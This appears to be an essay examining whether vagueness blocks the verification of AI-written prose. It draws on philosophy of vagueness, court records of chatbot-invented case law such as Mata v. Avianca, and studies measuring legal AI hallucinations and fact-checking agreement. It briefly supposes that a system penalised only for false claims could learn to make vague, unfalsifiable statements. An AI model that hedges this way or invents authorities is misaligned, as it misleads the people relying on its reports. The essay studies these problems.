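# How much does vagueness block the checking of AI output?

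## What vagueness is and why it could stop a checker

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Tall", "most", "red" and "safe" are all vague. Some people are tall and some are not, but for a few in between, neither their exact height nor any rule of English settles whether they are tall. Philosophers have worried about vagueness since antiquity, usually through puzzles such as which hair makes a man bald if he loses them one at a time. Lawyers meet it when an odd case comes up under a general rule. It has become a practical question about artificial intelligence because chatbots and similar systems now write a great deal of ordinary prose, and the people who rely on it want a way to tell which parts are true.

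One view, which I will call the pervasive-barrier view, is that ordinary prose contains too many vague words for anyone to check it reliably. The reply is that harmful errors, such as invented citations, wrong figures and events that never happened, are plainly false and have little to do with vagueness.

### What a checker needs

A checker is a program, person or panel that accepts or rejects a claim by a stated procedure. It needs a claim with a fixed condition for being true, and evidence about whether that condition holds. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in 1932" has such a condition, and newspapers from March of that year provide the evidence.

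Sometimes a claim can come with a certificate, which lets a checker confirm the claim by a short routine procedure without trusting its author. For example, a system that claims 4,294,967,297 is not prime can supply the number 641 as a certificate. Dividing by 641 gives exactly 6,700,417, which proves the claim even if the system is dishonest or incompetent. Prose rarely comes with anything this conclusive. The nearest equivalent is probably a quotation with a page number, which takes the reader straight to the passage but leaves open whether the passage supports the claim.

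Checking a claim requires a fixed condition for the claim to be true, and a vague claim may not have one. If it doesn't, more evidence will not help, and no certificate can exist because there is nothing definite to certify.

### Vague words and borderline claims

A vague term has no sharp boundary, so some possible cases are neither clearly in nor clearly out. A borderline claim is one that competent checkers with the same evidence cannot settle, because it falls where a vague term's boundary is unclear. Most of the dispute depends on distinguishing vague terms from borderline claims.

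In *Vagueness* (1923), the philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated the idea with baldness. Some men are certainly bald, some are certainly not, and some fall in between. Although "bald" is vague, "He is bald" is plainly true of a man with no hair and plainly false of a man with a full head of hair. It is borderline only when said of a man whose hair is thinning. So vagueness is a property of the word, but whether a sentence is borderline also depends on the facts about the person it describes.

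A clear-cut error is a false claim that competent checkers call false once they have the evidence, whatever cut-off they use. For example, if a summary contains the claim that most of 200 patients improved, and only 12 did, that is a clear-cut error even though "most" is vague, because nobody puts the cut-off for "most" as low as 6 per cent.

Several other problems can look like vagueness. The table below shows five versions of one sentence from an imaginary summary of a drug trial. Each version stops a checker for a different reason.

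| Sentence | Why a checker gets stuck | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients" (the count was 104 of 200) | Vague, and here borderline: some readers count any majority as "most", others want well over half | The count itself |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in diabetic men and women" | Ambiguous: the women may be the diabetic women or all the women | A choice between the readings |
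| "The drug lowered blood pressure more" | Underspecified: more than what? | The missing comparison |
| "A year after the trial, blood pressure was still lower in 131 patients" (nobody measured it then) | Unsettled for lack of evidence | Follow-up measurements |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure enough to justify its side effects" | Judgement criterion | Someone entitled to weigh the one against the other |

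An ambiguous claim has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be definitely true or false. A checker can test every reading, and if the claim is false on all of them, the ambiguity doesn't matter. An underspecified claim leaves out something a checker needs in order to judge it, such as who, when or compared with what. A claim unsettled for lack of evidence, such as the sentence about the 131 patients, has a precise meaning, but the available sources don't show whether it is true. A judgement criterion is a condition that no fixed procedure can apply, though many cases may be obvious. For example, a panel would quickly agree that the benefit of a drug that lowers blood pressure slightly but causes strokes does not justify its side effects.

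These categories overlap in practice. "The disclosure is adequate", a phrase typical of regulations, states a judgement criterion in vague words and often omits for whom the disclosure should be adequate. But the remedies differ, so a survey that classified all five sentences as vague would make vagueness look like a much bigger obstacle than it is.

Vagueness is also different from generality. "Between 100 and 150 patients improved" is true on any of 51 different counts, but the range has exact limits, so a checker can easily tell whether a given count falls within it. Russell drew this distinction himself, though his formal definition tends to blur it. He calls a representation vague when it fits many things equally well, such as a smudged photograph that might show Brown, Jones or Robinson. *Russell and Vagueness*, an article that defends him, treats the conflation of vagueness with generality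 as one of the two major complaints against his paper. The other is his thesis that all language is vague.

### The argument that nobody can check ordinary prose

The pervasive-barrier view starts from that thesis. Russell argued that vagueness extends beyond words for colours and baldness. A metre was then the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris, and the marks had some width, so the length was not exact. Even a proper name is vague, because being born and dying both take time and nobody can fix the moment when the name starts or stops applying. He argued that "or" and "not" are vague too, because we explain them through "true" and "false", which are only as precise as the sentences we apply them to.

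Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945) gives reason to doubt that defining terms more carefully can ever settle every case. Waismann introduced the idea of open texture to attack a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that ties what a statement means to how we could verify it. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his examples at length. Suppose you go next door and verify that there is a cat there, but it later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Or suppose a substance passes every chemical test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. Our past use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether the words still apply. Waismann took open texture to be different from vagueness, because people use "heap" and "pink" in a fluctuating way, while their use of "gold" may be perfectly steady. He thought more accurate rules could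 remove vagueness but not open texture, since nobody can foresee every case.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A checker can settle a claim only if the claim has a fixed condition for being true.
2. Every descriptive word has possible cases to which its application is undetermined, and sharper definitions leave further such cases behind.
3. So no claim in ordinary prose has a completely fixed condition for being true.
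4. The AI output that people most need to check is largely ordinary prose.
5. So no checker can reliably settle the AI output that people most need to check.

Neither Russell nor Waismann drew the last conclusion. Russell thought it a great mistake to suppose that vague knowledge must be false, and Waismann claimed only that *most* empirical concepts are open in this way.

The mistake is to infer that a claim is a borderline case because a word in it has possible borderline cases. Russell and Waismann give good reasons to believe that every word has some possible case where its application is unclear. But this stops a checker only if the case at hand is one of them. Someone who goes next door and finds an ordinary cat has not met a giant or resurrected one. Simon Blackburn's dictionary entry on open texture, which Shapiro and Roberts reproduce, uses the example of "mother". Technology may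 one day separate the woman who produces the ovum, the woman who carries the child and the woman who raises it (it already has, in some families), and then it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Where all three are one person, the word clearly applies. The premise that every claim needs a fixed condition is plausible only if it means a condition fixed for the facts at hand. Read that way, it does not support the conclusion that vagueness stops the checker, because a word with possible borderline cases can still have a condition fixed for those facts.

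Hanoch Ben-Yami, writing in *Philosophical Investigations*, also objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. I think this matters for checking. If I doubt whether I have looked closely enough at the cat, I should look again, but if I doubt what "cat" means, looking again is useless and somebody has to decide.

The barrier view has better arguments than the one above. One starts from Russell's observation that the penumbra, his word for the zone where a term becomes questionable, has no sharp edge either. We therefore cannot avoid vagueness by using words only outside that zone, and a checker has no exact way to separate borderline claims from clear ones. The reply to the earlier argument works here too, since plenty of claims lie nowhere near either edge, but any count of borderline claims will be slightly imprecise.

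Document length is a more serious problem. Suppose that only 2 per cent of the claims in a set of reports are borderline, independently of one another. A report with 100 claims then has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one borderline claim (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A checker could settle nearly every claim and still rarely be able to pass a whole report as true. How bad this is depends on whether the few borderline claims matter to anyone.

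Vague claims are also safer for a writer to make. Russell pointed out that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one because more possible facts would make it true. For example, you are safer in believing that a man is tall than that he is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in. A developer who penalised a system only for false claims might therefore end up with one that writes mostly vague claims. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it is a reason not to assume that the share of borderline claims will stay the same once checking begins.

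### The argument that the harmful errors are plain

The best-known reply to this sort of scepticism is H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning if we are to communicate at all, and that around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases. Logical deduction can't settle the cases in the penumbra, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies. But a penumbra requires a core, since, as Hart put it, "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". He thought American lawyers' preoccupation with the penumbra had confused them as badly as mechanical reasoning had confused the English.

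Hart's argument establishes that a core exists, but a word's core could still be tiny and its penumbra enormous. Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, claimed in "Easy Cases" (1985) that the clear applications of legal rules vastly outnumber the contested ones, and that we overlook them because they seldom give anyone a reason to go to court. Nobody litigates whether a 29-year-old may become president of the United States, because the Constitution sets the minimum age at 35. Schauer kept returning to the theme, and in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) he directly addressed whether decision by rules is possible at all.

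Applied to AI output, the reply becomes:

1. General words have a core of settled application.
2. Most of the cases to which people actually apply them fall in that core.
3. The AI errors that do harm, such as invented citations, wrong figures and events that never happened, fall in the core too: they are false wherever one draws the line.
4. A checker with the right evidence can settle claims that fall in the core.
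5. So vagueness blocks little of the checking that matters.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, would have objected to the first step. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his view that the language of a rule could never by itself determine a legal outcome. His counterexample was a working military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule against vehicles forbids it.

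I don't think Fuller's objection damages the reply as far as statements of fact go. Everyone in his story agrees that the object is a truck, and the doubt is over whether the rule, given its purpose, ought to apply to it. So "the memorial is a truck" is easy to check, but "the memorial complies with the park rules" may not be. The objection matters much more for AI systems that have to obey rules than for those that report facts.

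The weak premise is the one about which errors do harm, because we know only of the errors somebody caught. This should worry us by Schauer's own reasoning, which is that court reports give a distorted picture of the law because easy disputes seldom reach a court. Schauer adds in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that the case before a judge may not represent all the events a rule will cover.

With AI errors the distortion probably runs the other way. When a lawyer files a brief with invented case law in it, the opposing side looks for the decision, fails to find it, and the error goes on a list. Now take a chatbot that calls a treatment "generally safe", and a patient who relies on this and comes to harm. If "generally safe" is borderline for that treatment, nobody can show that the chatbot got anything wrong, and the episode very likely goes on no list. A collection of known AI errors would consist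 almost entirely of clear-cut ones whether harmful borderline claims were rare or common, so it cannot tell us which they are. (It cannot tell us how many clear-cut errors slipped through either. Plenty of invented facts presumably sit in documents that nobody ever checked.)

### What agreement between checkers can tell us

The obvious thing to do instead is to give the same claims to several people and see whether they agree. Researchers usually report the result as an agreement score, a measure of how often raters agree beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The commonest are Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with larger groups and with missing ratings. Kappa is

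κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict.

Suppose two checkers each judge 100 claims. Both accept 80, both reject 10, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 per cent. But each accepts 85 claims, so chance would produce agreement on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 74.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If they had both accepted 45, both rejected 45 and split on 10 as before, they would still agree on 90 per cent, but chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first case because two checkers who accept most claims will often agree by chance. Comparing kappa between studies is therefore risky without knowing what share of claims each checker accepted.

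You also can't tell from a score why the raters split. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* draws the same distinction for judges. Two judges may be inconsistent with each other, the law may be indeterminate, or one of them may be in error, and observed decisions can support only limited conclusions about each. Our two checkers might have split on the ten disputed claims because the claims are borderline. They might equally have read ambiguous sentences differently, or one might have missed a source that the other found, or made a mistake when tired. High agreement doesn't show that the checkers are right, since two checkers who both fail to look up an invented citation will still agree.

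### What would count in favour of each view

The dispute is over the borderline share, the fraction of a given set of claims that are borderline. This figure is meaningless unless the set is specified. It will be close to zero among errors that have already made the news, for the reasons above, and could be very high among sentences chosen because two raters disagreed about them. The most important set is high-stakes claims, meaning claims that would cause serious harm if they were false and someone acted on them.

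The useful measurement starts with a random sample of high-stakes claims from real AI output, drawn before anyone has looked for mistakes. Several competent checkers then judge each claim from the same evidence. Some of their disagreements will disappear once someone picks a reading, fills in a missing detail, finds another source or corrects a slip. If the checkers still disagree about a large share of the claims because they draw the line for some word in different places, the pervasive-barrier view is right about high-stakes claims. If that share is small, and nearly all the false claims in the sample are false on any reasonable cut-off, the reply is right.

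I doubt that any single percentage of borderline claims marks the point where one view becomes correct. If 5 per cent of the claims were borderline and they were scattered among minor details, most of the checking would be unaffected. The same 5 per cent would be a serious obstacle if they were mostly sentences such as "the patient is stable enough to go home", on which the whole decision rests.

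## Invented case law in court filings

Court filings are a good place to start counting errors because a judge has reviewed the filing behind each recorded error and written something about what was wrong. They also contain claims that are unusually easy to trace. An American lawyer who relies on an earlier decision gives a citation such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", which lists the parties, the volume and first page of the law report, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. Anyone with a law library can look it up. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce citations in this form whether or not the case exists, and since 2023 lawyers and people without lawyers have submitted a great many of these citations to courts.

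### The database

Most published counts come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has kept since April 2023. It includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, meaning false material that an AI system made up. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to list fake citations that no court has written about.

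On 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the file. The total had been 1,455 in mid-May. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of the year. People may have started checking their citations, or judges may have stopped mentioning the fake ones, and a list of decisions can't show which.

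The list is incomplete and contains some errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes it as crowd-sourced and so not definitive. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 117 American entries about lawyers and dropped three, because two concerned people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases. Lexis and Westlaw, the two big commercial legal databases, had attached their own warnings about suspect citations to 889 and 797 decisions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

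Charlotin sorts the errors in each decision into four kinds. Fabricated material, such as an invented case, does not exist. A false quote attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A misrepresented source is real but does not say what the filing claims, and outdated advice relies on law that a court or legislature has since undone. The legal website LawDistrict, cited in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), sorted 3,609 documented errors and found that 53 per cent were fabricated citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Outdated law is rare. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts of 30-odd instances of outdated advice and 15-odd of repealed law, out of about 1,800 cases.

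### How much a look-up would catch

Looking up whether a cited case or statute exists and searching the source for the quoted words both need almost no judgement. The 50 newest entries in the 30 May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database give an idea of how many faulty filings these checks would catch. He had coded the errors in 48 of them. In 40 of those, the filing cited at least one case, statute or rule that does not exist, so a look-up would have flagged it. Searching for the quoted words would have flagged five more. Of the remaining three, two contained invented material of another sort, which a law library would not help to check, and in one the only coded error was a misrepresented case.

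The two checks would have stopped 45 of the 48 filings, or 94 per cent. If the numbers beside each category are taken at face value, the filings contain 128 errors, of which 74 are fabrications, 19 are false quotes and 35 are misrepresentations. The checks would have found 91 of these errors, or 71 per cent, which is close to what LawDistrict's larger count implies. The share of filings stopped is higher because misrepresentations seldom appear alone. Of the 28 filings that contained at least one, 27 also contained an invented authority or a false quote. A clerk who made only these two checks would have known that nearly all of the filings were bad, but not which real cases they misrepresented.

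In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. A checker can establish this by looking up each case, whatever their view of vagueness. That does not show whether the other 46 cases support the points for which the filing cited them.

Errors that are easy to check can still have serious consequences. A California appeal court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras* on 28 May 2026. For that case, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge under "party using AI", along with one fabricated case and one misrepresented rule.

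### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss, and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and supplied what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

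Charlotin counts ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in the case. By that count, looking up the decisions and searching for the quoted words would catch 11 of the 18 errors, but somebody would have to read the cited decisions to find the other seven. His summary of the case describes the fabrications but not the misrepresentations, and most press accounts do the same.

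The aftermath shows that even the simplest check, looking up the case, has a weakness. Castel attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision, with a watermark warning against citing it. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text and linked the citations in it, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image. There is also a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, decided in 2008, which has nothing to do with airlines. A look-up therefore has to match the whole citation in a database that doesn't contain the fakes.

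### What one judge chose to count

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein reviewed two briefs full of bad citations by the lawyer Tricia Lindsay. According to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, he began by defining "fabricated". He counted only cases that nobody could find by name, or that were not at the cited location and had nothing to do with Lindsay's point. He excluded apparent typing errors, where the case exists and supports the point but is not at the volume or page given, and citations that were correct except for the case name. He also excluded real cases on the right topic whose holding (the point of law that the court actually decided) Lindsay had completely mischaracterised, although he called that grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions.

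This definition let the judge avoid every argument he might have had with Lindsay. She blamed typographical errors, secondary sources and the search functions of legal databases, and later suggested that the AI features of Lexis might have been responsible. None of that could explain the citations he had kept under the definition, and he ordered her to pay $2,500.

"Nothing to do with" is a vague phrase, since an invented citation could happen to point to a faintly relevant case, but the cases Gorenstein counted were far from the cut-off. His exclusion of completely mischaracterised holdings matters more here. These are clear-cut errors, since any lawyer who read the decision would call the brief wrong. He left them out because he had enough without them, not because they were borderline.

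An Illinois court went further. It imposed a sanction over misstated holdings, and remarked that these were not "nuanced differences".

### Which errors a program can test

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how much of this work software can do. They sorted the errors in real filings into five types, then took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case had decided, written by language models for an earlier study. Several AI systems then searched legal databases and the web and reported whatever looked wrong. The last column below gives the share of planted errors found by the agent that found the most, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

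| Type of error | What is wrong | What a checker needs | Found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A database of cases | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the volume-and-page reference belong to different cases | A database of cases | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the decision | The text of the decision | 95.2% |
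| Content misrepresentation | The real case does not support the point | The text, and somebody or something to understand it | 83.2% |
| Incorrect pincite | Right case, wrong page | The text with official page numbers | 52.8% |

The worst result was on page numbers, and vagueness did not cause it. Whether a passage is on page 511 or page 514 is a precise question, but free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. Missing access also causes false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener, the free database the agents used, could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds of them as fakes, and the GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter. The agents lacked the evidence to settle these claims, and a Westlaw subscription would settle most of them. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free public database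 covers the courts and one tribunal thought it reasonable to expect people to search it before citing a case.

False alarms were the GPT-5 agent's main weakness overall. Only about 41 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. About 76 per cent of the flags from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running on Opus 4.8, were correct, but it found only 63 per cent of the errors. A person still needs to check what either agent flags. These proportions would differ in real filings, because the researchers planted errors much more densely than they occur in practice.

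The researchers also found errors in the original briefs, all of which were written by people. One cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. Gorenstein would have excused that slip, but a look-up flags it just as it flags an invented case. The program doesn't need to distinguish the two, because either way the reference is wrong and somebody has to fix it.

The researchers declined to classify 22 passages. Fifteen of these are quotations that differ slightly from the source, for instance "fact checking" in a brief where the source had "factchecking". These are borderline cases, because whether a trivial change of spelling makes a quotation false depends on how strictly one takes the word "verbatim". Such a change seems unlikely to harm anyone. Others are on the list because the researchers could not find a case on Westlaw but weren't confident that it did not exist, which is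 a lack of evidence rather than vagueness.

### Arguable readings and plain falsehoods

Misrepresentation is the remaining category where vagueness could matter. Whether a case "supports" a proposition sounds like a matter of degree, and lawyers often argue for support that others don't see. Charlotin's entries record that a source was misrepresented but not how badly, so we can't tell from the coding alone how many were arguable readings.

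Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a misrepresentation label is arguable. A second expert from the team reviewed 40 of their misrepresentation labels and agreed with 38. The paper describes the other two as borderline. With so small a sample, the true share of borderline cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 17 per cent. If the same range held for the 26 per cent of LawDistrict's errors that were misrepresentations, arguable readings would make up between a fraction of one per cent and 4 or 5 per cent of all the errors that courts have recorded.

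The 5 per cent figure is probably too low for misrepresentations in general. Most of the planted ones were correct statements that a language model had altered to make them wrong. In one, members of the US Parole Commission were acting under the Eighth Amendment, when the case was about a statute on the government of Washington. A careless lawyer or chatbot paraphrasing a long judgment can make much subtler errors. Even so, the result is evidence that misrepresentation is not mostly a matter of opinion, since two people who knew the law read the same decisions and nearly always reached the same verdict.

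### The errors that no judge writes about

Like any list of known errors, the court data are limited to what the librarian at UNC calls "the instances when someone got caught". Charlotin can list an error only if somebody notices it and the court mentions it and connects it with AI.

When a lawyer overstates what a real case established, the judge ordinarily says that the precedent does not go that far and rejects the argument. Nobody calls this a hallucination, because lawyers have always overstated precedents.

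The harder test is whether courts also miss errors that are perfectly clear-cut but take work to find. It looks as though they do. Gorenstein said outright that he was leaving some out. The rarity of misrepresentation on its own, one filing in 48, fits the same explanation: a judge finds a fake and only then reads the rest of the brief with suspicion. (It also fits a simpler one, that the chatbots people use invent and misread in the same document, and the entries by themselves cannot separate the two.)

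Liu and colleagues took 300 statements from an earlier study in which language models had to state the main holding of a real case. That study counted an answer as sound if two answers from the same model agreed, and 115 of the 300 passed. Liu and colleagues compared all 300 with the decisions on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The models were old, and current systems would surely do better. But a misstated holding from a real case passes a check that only confirms the case exists, and a busy court may never notice the error.

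### Asking the questions instead of waiting for complaints

Magesh, Surani and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) by putting set questions to legal research tools and reading every answer. They were testing the sellers' advertised promise that searching a legal database before answering would avoid or even eliminate hallucinations.

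The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of selecting the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise to test whether the tool would accept it. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4 without a database for comparison.

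Magesh and colleagues then scored each answer by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. They marked a correct answer "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for its main points, and "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support them or did not apply. For example, the statement that the American constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

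On that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in just over one answer in six and Westlaw's tool in a third, hence the usually quoted range of 17 to 33 per cent. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60 per cent. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not offer these figures as the error rate of legal AI in ordinary use. The rates are also per answer, and longer answers have more room for error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219.

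Magesh and colleagues found a very different mix of errors from the one in court decisions. The tools occasionally fabricated material, such as a paragraph that Westlaw's tool invented and attributed to the bankruptcy rules, but mostly they cited real material and got it wrong. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided, so a citation look-up would not have caught the error. Between 23 and 38 per cent of each tool's hallucinated answers relied at least partly on an inapplicable authority, meaning one from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, or one that a later court had overruled. Outdated and repealed law together account for about 2 or 3 per cent of the cases in Charlotin's list. The categories do not match exactly, and a tool with a legal database will invent less than a chatbot without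 one, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless courts are overlooking a good deal of inapplicable or outdated law.

Magesh and colleagues print 20 examples of these misreadings, and reading the cited source settles nearly all of them. In several, the tool stated the opposite of what the court had held. In one, Westlaw's tool said that a Nebraska court had reversed the Supreme Court of the United States, which it has no power to do. Only one example seems to depend on a vague word. Lexis+ AI wrote that a federal appeal court had not "definitively" ruled on a question, and the researchers marked this wrong because the court's most recent decision controlled and the contrary rulings were older and came from lower courts. A lawyer could quibble with that. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so one in 20 is not an estimate of how often vagueness makes a misreading arguable.

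Their check on their own scoring is more informative. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions and had not discussed the task with the others, scored 48 of the answers again as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. This person agreed with the original label on 41 of the 48 (85.4 per cent), for a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 37 per cent, roughly what one expects when three labels are used fairly evenly, so a lopsided distribution of labels did not inflate the agreement rate.

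Seven disagreements in 48 is a much higher rate than the two in 40 that the Princeton team found. Some were probably slips, and others may have been about whether an answer was complete rather than whether it was true. Magesh and colleagues concede that support may come in degrees. For example, a citation to a case that a later court has overruled might still help a lawyer begin researching a question. Their rule was to score such a citation as misgrounded. Without that rule, two careful lawyers could easily have disagreed about how to label it.

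## Chatbot answers to rumours in Japan

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set for fact-checking software, is closer to an ordinary sample than court records, which list only the errors that somebody noticed, or the questions used by Magesh and colleagues, who chose hard ones on purpose. It uses chatbot answers to questions about rumours that had circulated on social media. Paid checkers examined every claim in the answers, including the ones that looked fine. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 85 questions, 170 answers and 1,913 claims.

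### From rumour to labelled claim

The questions come from JSocialFact, a set of 385 that Nakazato, Onishi and Suzuki (2024) describe in *ソーシャルメディアからの偽誤情報データセット作成とLLM正確性ベンチマークの構築*. They started from Japanese posts on X that carried a Community Note, a correction that X publishes only if a varied group of raters finds it helpful. Niwa and colleagues drew 85 of the questions at random. They include whether calling an ambulance is free in Japan, whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, and whether an airline's vegan meal in business class was a single banana. Of the 85 questions, 24 concern medicine and health, 12 nuclear energy, and 12 the economy.

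Two models, picked at random from a pool of eleven, answered each question. The pool included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Japanese models. The models were old by 2026, so the error rates below may not hold for current chatbots.

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, then split each answer into single statements that a person could check one at a time. It followed a prompt from *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model also replaced pronouns with names, restored missing times, causes and comparisons, added background that the answer left implicit, and revised each statement to be concrete and objectively checkable.

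The same model wrote a keyword search for each claim. The researchers kept only results from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, which covers government bodies, universities, companies, newspapers and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed the verdict. Each claim had 9.4 pages on average and at most ten.

Three professional annotators separately read those pages and labelled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough information or "unevaluable", meaning that it looks like an assertion but nobody could verify it even in principle. They also recorded whether the claim answered the question directly, supplied related information or was irrelevant. The labels hold as of a stated date, normally the day the researchers collected the pages, such as 15 February 2026. Without a date, many of the claims would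 be underspecified, since the answers to 46 per cent of the questions can change over time. The three checks together took about nine minutes and cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length.

### What the annotators could not settle

| Label | Direct answers | Supplementary | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 (51.8%) | 625 (50.0%) | 54 (30.0%) | 929 (48.6%) |
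| Refuted | 70 (14.5%) | 172 (13.8%) | 8 (4.4%) | 250 (13.1%) |
| Not enough information | 140 (29.0%) | 345 (27.6%) | 74 (41.1%) | 559 (29.2%) |
| Unevaluable | 23 (4.8%) | 108 (8.6%) | 44 (24.4%) | 175 (9.1%) |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

The annotators settled about two thirds of the 483 claims that directly answer a question. They lacked the evidence to settle another 29 per cent and found only 4.8 per cent unevaluable. The unevaluable share is higher among supplementary claims, at 8.6 per cent, and among irrelevant ones, at 24 per cent. But lack of evidence is about as common among supplementary claims as among direct answers.

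The questions probably explain part of this. Asking whether a rumour is true invites a definite answer, but the advice and caveats around that answer can be vague. The choice of rumours matters too, because JSocialFact includes a rumour only if X's raters accepted a note about it. The set will therefore tend to miss rumours too vague to correct in a way raters would accept. It still includes some indefinite ones, since Nakazato and colleagues give "cannot say" or "unknown" as the right answer to 76 of the 385 questions.

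A direct answer is not necessarily a high-stakes claim, either. The baking soda question and the banana question count equally here.

### Why "unevaluable" is not a count of vague claims

The annotation guidelines class four kinds of statement as "unevaluable", and only one involves vagueness. It covers claims that use relative terms such as "many" or "sufficient" without a standard, for example that the Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarships for foreign students. The others are conditionals about events that may not have happened, value judgements, such as that the government should be more transparent, and remarks by the chatbot about itself, such as that it cannot give details of an incident. Niwa and colleagues don't report how many claims are of each kind. Some of the 23 unevaluable direct answers may be refusals, because the guidelines treat "I do not know" as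 a direct answer.

Even the scholarship sentence may not be borderline. Under the guidelines it is unevaluable because of its wording, whatever the size of the budget, and it would be evaluable if it gave a figure such as 22.2 billion yen. If the government spent ten times as much on these scholarships as any other country, competent checkers would presumably agree that the budget was large, but the sentence would still be unevaluable. The number of sentences labelled unevaluable can therefore be higher than the number of borderline claims.

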